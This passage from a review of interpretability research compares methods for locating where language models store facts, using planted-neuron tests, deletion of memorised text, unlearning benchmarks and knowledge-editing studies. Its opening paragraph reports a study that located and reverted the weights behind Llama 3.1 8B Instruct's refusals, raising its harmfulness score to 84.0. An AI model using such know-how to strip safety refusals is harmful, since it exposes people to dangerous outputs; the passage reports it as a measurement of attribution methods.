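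Outcomes that the ranking was not trained on give better evidence. Arora and colleagues used a version of their method to find which weights make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests, ranking rows of the weight matrices instead of neurons. A separate model graded the answers to harmful prompts, and they trained the ranking to raise those grades. They then restored the top 1% of weights to their values before instruction training. The harmfulness score rose from 2.6 to 84.0, as intended. Two abilities that the training had not tested changed little: accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81.0% to 79.5%, and the score for following instructions fell from 74.7% to 71.7%. When they used a sampled version of IG to choose weights for the same objective, harmfulness rose less, to 59.5, and the instruction-following score fell further, to 47.5%. In this case, the trained ranking separated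 refusal from the model's other abilities much better than the gradient-based one.

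## Can the methods find neurons that were planted in advance?

Ablation can't show whether a neuron stores information or only helps to retrieve it. To test storage, researchers choose some weights in advance, train only those weights on new information, and check whether an attribution method finds them. Learned masks have found planted neurons much better than integrated gradients (IG) in language models, but they did less well in small networks with planted circuits. The significance of both results depends on whether the planted weights really are the right answer.

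### A new sentence in chosen value vectors

Chang and colleagues call their planting test INJ, short for injection. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained only on older text. For each sentence, the test has four steps.

1. Take a fresh copy of the model and draw a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors from all layers.
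2. Train only those vectors on the sentence, leaving every other weight unchanged, until the average loss per token falls below 0.05. The model then gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
3. Score every neuron for this sentence and select the top k% in each layer.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the planted neurons that are among those selected.

GPT2-XL has 307,200 neurons, so planting 1% means planting 3,072. If a method also selects 1%, the two sets are the same size, so recall equals the share of selected neurons that are planted. Each sentence has its own random set of planted neurons, so a method can't do well by always picking neurons that matter for text in general.

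Chang and colleagues tested five methods. Zero-Out sets neurons to zero one at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. This static score did badly in Yu and Ananiadou's knockout test. IG is the whole-layer version of integrated gradients and follows the code of the *knowledge neurons* project. The other two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask.

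### Slimming and Hard Concrete

Both masks come from network pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts it can do without. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. All of these numbers start at 1, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed:

$$\min_m\ \ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

Here $\ell(m)$ is the model's loss on the sentence with the mask in place. The other term penalizes keeping neurons on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If turning a neuron down barely raises the loss, the penalty pushes its $m_i$ towards 0. After training, $m_i$ is the neuron's attribution score.

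Slimming tends to leave most neurons with mask values between 0 and 1, which is a problem because the final selection either keeps a neuron or drops it. A mask of 0.5 on many neurons may preserve the sentence without showing which of them could preserve it if the rest were turned off.

Hard Concrete pushes the mask towards exactly 0 or 1 by making it random during training. At each step it draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for every neuron and computes

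$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log m_i\right)\right),\qquad \bar m_i=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,\hat m_i-0.1)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A small $\beta$ moves the result towards one of the two ends. With $m_i=1$ and $u=0.7$, for example, $\hat m_i$ is 0.70 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.97 if $\beta$ is 0.25. The formula for $\bar m_i$ then stretches the range slightly and cuts off the ends, so anything below 0.08 becomes 0 and anything above 0.92 becomes 1. The penalty is the probability that a neuron's mask isn't 0, so the method saves nothing by keeping a neuron at 0.3 instead of 1. The final score is $\sigma(\log m_i)$.

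### How many planted neurons each method found

The table shows each method's percentage recall when it selects as many neurons as the researchers planted. In each cell, the number before the slash is for 1% planted and the number after it is for 0.1%. Chang and colleagues didn't run Zero-Out on the largest model because it takes so much computation.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
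|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 56.4 | 29.7 / 47.5 | 34.3 / 48.5 | 36.8 / 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 / 58.9 | 19.3 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 48.3 | 39.9 / 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 / 54.1 | 4.1 / 14.3 | 10.6 / 16.5 | – |
| IG | 20.5 / 53.5 | 4.3 / 13.8 | 11.6 / 18.0 | 12.8 / 29.3 |
| Activations | 3.0 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 21.6 | 7.9 / 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 |

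All five methods beat chance, but a method can do that and still select mostly the wrong neurons. With 1% of GPT2-XL's neurons planted, Hard Concrete found about 910 of the 3,072, IG about 130, Zero-Out about 125 and random selection about 30. IG therefore found about four times as many as chance, but 96% of the neurons it selected were not planted ones. Selecting five times as many neurons raised recall to 48.1% for Hard Concrete but only 13.3% for IG.

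Even a perfect method would score below 100%, because the planted neurons are spread unevenly across the layers while every method selects the same number from each. In GPT-2 small with 0.1% of neurons planted, or about 37 across 12 layers, a perfect method would score roughly 77%. Slimming's 58.9% is about three-quarters of that.

Selecting the same number of neurons from each layer usually helps, though. When Chang and colleagues instead ranked all the neurons of GPT2-XL in a single list, with 1% planted, recall fell from 4.3% to 1.4% for IG and from 19.3% to 5.2% for Slimming. They explain that the methods give higher scores to neurons in the lowest layers, so a single list contains hardly any from the upper ones. Recall for Hard Concrete fell less, from 29.7% to 21.8%.

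The results barely changed when the researchers planted the sentences in different random neurons of GPT-2 small, or when they doubled the number of sentences. Increasing the number of integration steps from 20 to up to 300 did not improve IG. But the learned masks were sensitive to settings such as the size of the penalty, so someone using them on a new model would have to tune these settings again.

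The masks were also much faster than IG. For one passage in Pythia-6.9B, scoring took 0.3 seconds with Activations, 12 seconds with Slimming, about a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with IG and 8.5 hours with Zero-Out. IG is slow here because it repeats its 20-step path for each of the 32 layers and each of the 48 tokens to be predicted, or 30,720 steps in all, while a mask adjusts every neuron at once.

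### Do the rankings agree?

Chang and colleagues report that the five methods rank in the same order on INJ and their other benchmark, DEL, with Hard Concrete first, Slimming close behind, then Zero-Out and IG, and Activations last. INJ has 24 results per method, from four models, two planting ratios and three selection sizes. Hard Concrete and Slimming did better than the other three methods in all 24, although in one GPT-2 small result Hard Concrete's lead over IG was not statistically significant.

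The rest of the ranking is less stable. Slimming beat Hard Concrete in eight of the 24 results and tied with it in one more. Activations beat IG in nine of the 24, including eight of the twelve for the Pythia models. When 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-2.8B were planted and each method selected 0.5%, Activations found 52.5% of the planted neurons and IG found 30.2%.

That is odd, because the Activations score doesn't depend on which token the neuron promotes. Training may lengthen the planted value vectors, and Activations multiplies by their length. The effect would be stronger when fewer vectors have to hold the whole sentence, which is where the score did best. If so, Activations was detecting a side effect of the planting rather than the neurons that matter most to the sentence. This is a guess, because Chang and colleagues don't report the lengths, but it fits the results on text that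 the models memorised in ordinary training, where Activations made the models forget less of the target than any other method did.

### Deleting text that a model memorised by itself

DEL, short for deletion, uses passages that the models could already reproduce almost word for word, rather than planting new ones. For the Pythia models, Chang and colleagues gave each model 32 tokens from its training text and kept the passage if the model could reproduce the next 48 nearly perfectly. This produced 505 passages per model. OpenAI hasn't released GPT2-XL's training text, so the researchers searched by hand and found 105 passages, including poems, software licences and the signs of the zodiac.

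For each memorised passage, they chose a small share of the neurons in every layer except the bottom one and set them to zero. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that target passage and in the other memorised passages. A good method should erase the target without affecting the others. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with the target before the slash and the other passages after it.

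| Method | GPT2-XL, 0.1% | GPT2-XL, 0.5% | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% | Pythia-2.8B, 0.5% | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% | Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.6 / 2.4 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 29.0 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 29.2 / 3.8 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 30.5 / 3.5 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 17.4 / 3.3 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 24.1 / 4.2 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 29.8 / 3.1 | 46.1 / 4.8 | 14.8 / 1.1 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – | – |
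| IG | 25.8 / 2.2 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 16.7 / 0.9 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 16.9 / 2.3 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 14.8 / 3.0 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 13.0 / 3.1 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 2.5 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The learned masks, which had found the most planted neurons, also erased the most. Removing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B with Hard Concrete erased more than half of the target, but it also lowered the score on the other passages by 14.7 points. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.52, or about 10%. IG did less damage to other passages than the masks but erased less of the target, which Chang and colleagues describe as a trade-off.

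Part of that trade-off disappears when we compare selections that erase about the same amount. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered the target by 29.2 points and other texts by 3.8, while removing the 0.5% selected by IG lowered the target by 32.3 and other texts by 4.9. Hard Concrete needed a fifth as many neurons and was slightly more selective. In Pythia-2.8B the same comparison favours IG, which lowered the target by 30.3 points and other texts by 2.1, against 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete. So IG affects other texts less mostly because it erases less, except in Pythia-2.8B.

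Zero-Out was worse than both masks everywhere and worse than IG in Pythia-2.8B, even though a test that zeroes neurons should favor it. It measures the effect of each neuron alone, while the test removes hundreds or thousands together. A mask is trained on many neurons at once, so it can account for neurons that compensate for each other, like the two in the OR network.

DEL also favors the masks more than INJ does, because training a mask and running a knockout both set activations to zero and measure the loss on the target. In INJ, training rewards a mask for choosing the neurons whose weights the researchers changed only because those neurons presumably help the model predict the sentence. The masks' lead in INJ is therefore better evidence than their DEL results that learning which neurons are sufficient can also show where information is stored.

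### Personal data in known parameters

Boglioni and colleagues planted information on a larger scale to test unlearning methods, which are meant to make a trained model forget something. Their testbed, LACUNA, contains two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training both on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, for 1,200 fictional people.

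Each of six groups of people had its own random 5% of the parameters, with no overlap. Text about a group's members updated only that group's parameters, while ordinary text updated the entire model. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed little.

Boglioni and colleagues then ran unlearning methods and recorded how much each parameter changed. They scored these changes in several ways, including by size and by whether they reversed what the planting had done. Their precision measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a random parameter inside the forget groups' 15% scores higher than a random one outside it, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They used each method's best result.

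They tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the model to give low probability to the data it should forget, and may change any weight.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to keep pull in different directions, and edits only those.
- AlphaEdit changes the down projections of a few early MLP blocks, in layers that earlier work with causal tracing had pointed to.

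For comparison, an oracle method is given the true location. It changes only the planted parameters, lowering the probability of the data to forget and raising that of the data to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses. Its token columns give the percentage of tokens that the 1B model still predicted correctly after unlearning.

| Method | Tokens to forget | Tokens to keep | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B |
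|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 0.911 |

The other kinds of data gave almost the same AUCs. SimNPO erased most of the email addresses but changed planted and other parameters nearly indiscriminately, so the absence of the addresses from a model's output is not evidence that the edit was precise. SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

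The researchers next trained the edited models on other personal data, then asked them up to 200 times for each email address they should have forgotten. The model edited with the oracle revealed the fewest addresses, while those edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed many. SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers as well as the oracle did.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise localisation makes unlearning more robust, but the experiment only partly supports this. The oracle's AUC is high by construction, because it can't change anything outside the known location. The oracle also uses a different training objective from the other methods. Running the same objective on the whole model, or on a random 15% of it, would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing the location.

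LACUNA also doesn't test neuron scores, and in its present form it couldn't. Boglioni and colleagues chose individual parameters at random, so every neuron has about 15% of its weights in the forget groups, and even a perfect neuron ranking would do no better than chance. For the same reason, AlphaEdit and MemFlex can't gain precision by targeting particular layers or modules, because the planted parameters are equally dense in all of them.

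The researchers also tried masks made of whole MLP neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the data about equally well. The researchers preferred masks of individual parameters because they work for any architecture. Releasing the whole-neuron versions would let others test IG, patching and learned masks on models trained with much more text than a single sentence.

### Circuits that researchers specify first

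INJ and LACUNA specify where information goes, but not how the rest of the model uses it. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) specify the whole computation. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to carry out simple programs and one to name the person who receives a gift. They decided beforehand which attention heads and MLP blocks in each model should do which part of the work.

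They started from a known circuit, usually a program that a tool called Tracr had turned into transformer weights. Tracr's own models make poor test cases because most of their weights are zero, unlike those of a normally trained network. So the researchers trained new transformers to behave like the circuit under patching. Each training step does three things:

1. Replace one variable in the known circuit with its value on another input, do the same to the matching part of the transformer, and train the transformer to give the circuit's output.
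2. Replace a part of the transformer that has no role in the circuit, and train the transformer to give the original answer anyway.
3. Train the unmodified transformer to give the right answer.

Step 2 is new in this method. Without it, a model can answer perfectly and pass every test on the matching parts while other parts still contribute to its answers. Gupta and colleagues found this in models trained without step 2. In the 16 models they studied in detail, step 2 reduced the effect of patching outside components to zero or nearly zero.

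They used these 16 models to test five ways of finding the circuit's connections. ACDC removes connections one at a time, starting at the output, and keeps those whose removal changes the result too much. It did significantly better than plain attribution patching and two versions of a learned mask, one for components and one for connections. The difference between ACDC and attribution patching with IG was not statistically significant. A random ACDC result is higher than a random result from the component mask about 74% of the time.

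This is nearly the reverse of the INJ results, where learned masks clearly did best. Gupta and colleagues suspect their training is the cause. They trained the models until every patching test was passed, which left very small gradients, and both masks and attribution patching depend on gradients. IG seems unaffected, perhaps because it collects gradients between two inputs instead of at one point.

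They also call the benchmark a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on such small models won't succeed on large ones. But they attribute the weak results of attribution patching to unusually small gradients. If that is right, the method may work better in an ordinary language model, as it did when Kramár and colleagues checked it against exact patching in Pythia.

None of these tests required a method to find a neuron, since the smallest units were attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them. One finding still applies to neurons. When Gupta and colleagues replaced outside components with their average values, the outputs stayed almost the same, but setting some of those components to zero had large effects. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Step 2 had trained these components to be constant but not necessarily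 zero, and the rest of the model had come to rely on the constant. A method with a zero baseline, such as knowledge-neuron IG, would probably rank such a component highly, and the answer key would count this as an error even though the model does fail without it.

### Is the planted answer the right one?

The answer key in INJ can be wrong in two ways. First, a planted neuron may store none of the sentence. Training changes the neuron's value vector $v_i$ but not $k_i$, the weights that determine when it activates. The neuron contributes $a_i v_i$, so if its activation $a_i$ is close to zero on every token of the sentence, it contributes almost nothing, however training changes $v_i$. INJ picks neurons at random, so it probably includes some like this, and a method that correctly leaves them out loses recall.

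Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some planted vectors may not contribute. Planting fewer neurons should reduce this problem, because the model then has to use a larger share of them. Recall did rise when they planted 0.1% instead of 1%, even though a random guess was ten times less likely to hit a planted neuron. This suggests that some of the neurons missed at 1% were ones the model didn't need.

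The opposite error is to mark an unchanged neuron as wrong when it helps to produce the sentence. One version of the Gamma sentence begins "Gamma variant is one of the variants". Any of these models could predict "of" after "one" before the planting, using neurons that were never changed. Early neurons and attention heads also have to detect "Gamma" and activate the planted neurons. An attribution score is meant to find all of these contributors, but INJ tests only whether a method finds the changed weights. Comparing each neuron's score before and after the planting would help to separate the planted neurons from those that already predicted "of", since the latter would contribute both times.

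Neither error obviously favors Hard Concrete over IG, so INJ is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how good each one is. A recall of 4.3% doesn't mean that 96% of IG's neurons are irrelevant to the sentence.

It is less clear that pretraining stores information in a similar way. Boglioni and colleagues criticise INJ for training on the new sentence alone, without ordinary text to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable. Pretraining also changes every weight in a neuron, including those that determine when it activates, so it can make a neuron specialise in a fact, whereas INJ has to use whatever neurons it draws. If pretraining does produce such specialised neurons, natural facts might be easier to find than planted ones.

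They might also be harder to find, because a model that can use all its weights may spread a fact over many of them. In LACUNA, neither model memorised the personal data to a usable degree when each group had 1% or 2% of the parameters, and 5% was the smallest share that worked. The models memorised more when they were trained without restriction. INJ needs far fewer weights because each copy of the model has to learn only one sentence.

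DEL gives some direct evidence about text that a model memorised naturally. In GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues found that removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers erased much more of the target passage than removing the same number from a single layer, except in the lowest layer, where the removal also damaged other passages. Planting neurons in many layers therefore seems realistic, at least for memorised passages. It is harder to say whether a few neurons per layer hold most of a passage, because Pythia-6.9B still predicted roughly 40% of the tokens correctly after the removal of Hard Concrete's top 0.5% of neurons, about 2,500.

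## Do the chosen neurons belong to one fact, and does finding them help to edit it?

A successful edit is much weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than it seems. If the neurons that Dai and colleagues found for "Dublin" hold Ireland's capital, changing them should change the model's answer about Ireland and leave its other answers alone, so editing looks like a natural test of attribution. Meng and colleagues also linked editing to location when they reported that factual associations in GPT "correspond to a localized computation that can be directly edited". But later work found that edits succeed almost as well in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored.

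### How many facts share a neuron?

Dai and colleagues counted the knowledge neurons that pairs of facts shared. Each fact had roughly four. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The neurons are therefore quite specific to a relation but less specific to a fact. Nearly a third of the neurons for one fact also appeared for another fact with the same relation, so those neurons may respond to a request for a capital, or promote capitals in general. Some may just promote an answer that many facts share, such as a common native language.

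Dai and colleagues also measured how active the neurons were on web texts. The average activation was 0.485 at a blank that replaced the answer in texts mentioning both the subject and the answer. It was 0.019 at a random blank in texts found by searching for the subject alone, and −0.018 in unrelated texts. This contrast is weak evidence that the neurons belong to one fact, because the missing word was the fact's answer only in the first group. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would show the same pattern. Comparing sentences about the capital with tourist material avoids this problem, but they show such comparisons for only three facts. Texts about Dublin that never mention Ireland would be a better control.

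### Rewriting and erasing facts in BERT

To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues took a fact's knowledge neurons and dropped any that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation shared. They then changed the value vectors of the rest:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i-t+8t'$$

Here $t$ is the word embedding of the old answer and $t'$ that of the new one. The test covered ten facts from each relation. The old answer stopped being BERT's top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. So about one edit in seven removed the old answer without installing the new one. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers and never made the new answer the top prediction.

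The formula gives a reason to doubt that this result shows where BERT stores the fact. When neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, the edit changes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream by $a_i(8t'-t)$, which points mostly towards the new answer. Editing any neuron that is strongly active at the blank can therefore promote the new answer, whatever its value vector contained before. A random neuron usually has an activation near zero, so editing it does almost nothing. A stricter comparison would edit neurons that are just as active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

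In a second experiment, they tried to erase whole relations. For a given relation, they chose the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. The table shows perplexity before and after. A larger rise means more erasure in the middle column and more damage in the last.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
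| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

The edit did little damage to other relations, which is good evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation. The evidence that it erased knowledge is weaker. BERT's perplexity on birthplaces was 1,450 before the edit, about the same as guessing among 1,450 words, so there was little knowledge to erase. The edit had the smallest effect on citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best. Perplexity on citizenship was 38 after the edit, still much better than on birthplaces before any editing.

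Dai and colleagues presented both experiments as a proof of concept. Yao and colleagues tested knowledge-neuron edits on other datasets and larger models. The edits produced the requested answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, and the rate was lowest for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

The editing method ROME is much more reliable. It makes a rank-one change to the down projection of one MLP layer, adding some multiple of a single vector to every value vector in the layer. In GPT-J the default is layer 6, which Meng and colleagues chose because causal tracing showed large average effects in early layers. But the effects can vary between facts, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing predicts the best place to edit each one.

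They used 652 facts that GPT-J already predicted correctly, and edited each one separately at layer 6 and at eight other layers from the first to the last. They computed two numbers for each fact at each of these layers.

- The tracing effect is the share of the answer's lost probability that returns when the experimenter restores five neighbouring MLP layers in a run with a noisy subject. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0 and restoring the layers brings it back to 0.46, the effect is 0.5.
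- The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that takes it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

At layer 6, tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should be positive if editing works best where the fact is stored. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but editing within that range still worked.

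Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores is explained by the choice of edited layer and by the tracing effect. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Much of the first figure may reflect the failure of edits at the last layer, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Nearly all edits at those other layers succeeded, which also left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result held for methods and measures where scores were not so close to the maximum. When the researchers scored ROME's edits by how well they carried over to paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

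They also suspected that inserting a false fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they designed four others. The ranges in the table cover ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer and fine-tuning five layers.

| What the edit tries to do | Variation explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Restore the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 points |
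| Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 points |
| Force the true answer when the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 points |

The last edit has little practical use, but it is the closest match to causal tracing because the goal of both is to recover the true answer from a noisy subject. Even for this edit, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone, when five layers were fine-tuned. That gain was statistically significant and equals about 9% of the variation that the choice of layer had left unexplained, but it would rarely help someone decide where to edit.

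Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails because most facts are spread over many layers, so that every edit hits part of the fact. The results were nearly the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also replaced tracing with zeroing the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens, and again found almost no correlation with edit success. This matters for knockout tests because a layer can be important under ablation without being a better place to edit. All these tests compared layers in two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and none included integrated gradients (IG) or individual neurons.

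### An edit can succeed without finding the fact

The residual stream helps explain this result. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Dublin" and is the only place where the model stores the fact. Another neuron, in a different layer, is unrelated to Ireland but has an activation of 2 on the same prompt. If an editor changes the second neuron's value vector so that each unit of activation adds 5 to the logit of "Paris", that neuron now adds 10, and the model answers "Paris" even though the first neuron still adds 3 to "Dublin".

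A gradient-based editing method searches for a change that produces the requested answer, and it does not have to find the weights that produced the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is how ROME can override information that built up over five or ten other layers. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. They admit that even this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right kind of input from earlier ones.

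A successful edit is therefore evidence about where a fact is stored only to the extent that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. Since ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at layer 6 is almost no evidence about whether the fact is stored there. The same objection applies to Chun and Hur's comparison of IG with causal tracing, because they judged the methods by how well edits worked in the layers selected using each method. Their results can help someone choose a layer to edit, but they don't show which method found the fact.

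Causal tracing can be defended on the grounds that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing is used to find where a running model carries information about the answer, while an editor needs to know where a change to the weights will best alter that answer. Hase and colleagues accept this defence. They say their results don't make tracing wrong, and they credit it with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best. But if the questions differ, editing can't confirm a tracing result any more than it can refute one.

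Location should matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it. In LACUNA, an oracle method was given the locations where the researchers had planted email addresses, and the resulting model revealed fewer of them after further training. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for edits that made the true answer less likely, which seems to count against this. But that experiment measured only how far the answer's probability fell, and a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain it.

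### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

A neuron could be specific to something other than a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar. They searched BERT for the neurons responsible for choosing correctly among "this", "that", "these" and "those", using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

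The procedure found two main neurons. One appeared in every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other in most combinations with "this" or "that". Neither appeared in combinations of the opposite grammatical number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, which the search hadn't used, so the neuron seems to respond to plurality in general.

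But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect reflects how often words occur together, and that the rule of grammar only approximately describes it.

The grammar neurons looked much like the fact neurons, and both groups were mostly in BERT's top layers. The researchers also measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same pattern every time). Similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for eight kinds of agreement between determiner and noun, and from 0.21 to 0.87 for different kinds of fact. These results undermine the idea that upper-layer neurons with consistent scores are a special store of factual knowledge, because the same procedure finds similar neurons for a choice that involves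 no facts about the world.

Suppressing the number neurons changed probabilities but rarely the final choice. In the test with the largest effect, BERT's accuracy in choosing the determiner fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues argue from this that the neurons concentrate information but the rest of the model determines the final choice. The result shows that the neurons are seldom necessary for choosing the right word, but they could still contain grammatical information. Suppressing them might not change the choice if BERT already gives the right word a much higher probability, or if other neurons also raise that probability.

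### Symmetry and synonyms

Someone who learns a fact can usually recognise it when it is worded differently. Niu and colleagues based two tests on this idea and applied them to facts they had edited with ROME in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B.

The symmetry test checks whether an edit to a one-to-one relation also holds in reverse. The researchers edit the model to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, then prompt it with "Rome is the capital of" and check whether it is more likely to answer "Canada" than "Italy". They ran this test on 703 facts and a mirror-image version on 234 more. The synonym test has 568 cases. In one, they change the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras to linguistics, then check whether the model is more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher.

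ROME produced the requested answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time in both models. Its scores for symmetry and synonyms were much lower. In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to replace "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person who treats a toothache. After the edit, the model's answer was a lawyer for "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

The symmetry test is arguably too strict. The edit does not imply that Rome has stopped being the capital of Italy, so a person who believed the new claim might still finish the sentence with "Italy". A model may also store the two directions of a fact separately. The synonym failures are harder to excuse, because someone who works in linguistics is a linguist.

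Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or patterns in which words follow which, and that these don't amount to knowledge. Their two tests support this description of what ROME writes into a model, but are much weaker evidence about what the model stored before the edit. If an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere in the model, the edit's narrowness needn't reflect how the model stored the original fact. Niu and colleagues also didn't run the two tests on knowledge-neuron edits.

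They disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They attribute the problem to researchers looking only at MLP weights, and expect better edits from studying the whole circuit, including attention. For comparing attribution methods, which prompts a neuron affects matters more than whether to call the content "knowledge". A neuron's role is narrower than its label suggests if it affects "toothache" but not "tooth pain", and broader if it affects "scattered" as well as "those".

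### Do the important parts stay important during training?

ROME changes the weights in one operation, but many methods first locate the important parts of a model and then train only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that this can fail even if the parts are located accurately, because training changes which parts matter. They studied whole weight matrices in attention heads and MLP blocks, so their results apply to neurons only indirectly.

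Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a range of tasks and searched for the circuit behind each task during training. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the causal effect of every connection. Circuits moved during ordinary fine-tuning even when the model began with perfect accuracy on the chosen examples. Attention usually moved more than the MLP blocks. On two factual tasks in Mistral-7B, the distance was about 1.2 for attention and 0.4 for the MLP blocks, compared with about 1.6 and 0.8 on two pattern-based tasks. Some of this movement may be noise, because circuits from two random samples of the same task also differed.

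The researchers then compared three ways to train Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its ability to answer science questions. They updated every weight, only 800 components from the arithmetic circuit, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random choice, so updating fewer weights seems to have helped regardless of which ones were updated. When the researchers varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for both circuit and random components.

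Chen and colleagues suspect that localisation has looked successful elsewhere because researchers often test it on factual knowledge, which depends more on the slow-moving MLP blocks. To check this, they made the model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge and, separately, the ability to continue a repeated pattern.

| What the model should forget | Components updated | Accuracy on what it should forget | Accuracy on science questions |
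|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Biology | From the circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Repeated patterns | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Repeated patterns | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Repeated patterns | From the circuit | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Localisation helped more for biology, as they predicted, but it beat random selection by only about two points on each measure. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that localisation is very useful, even for facts.

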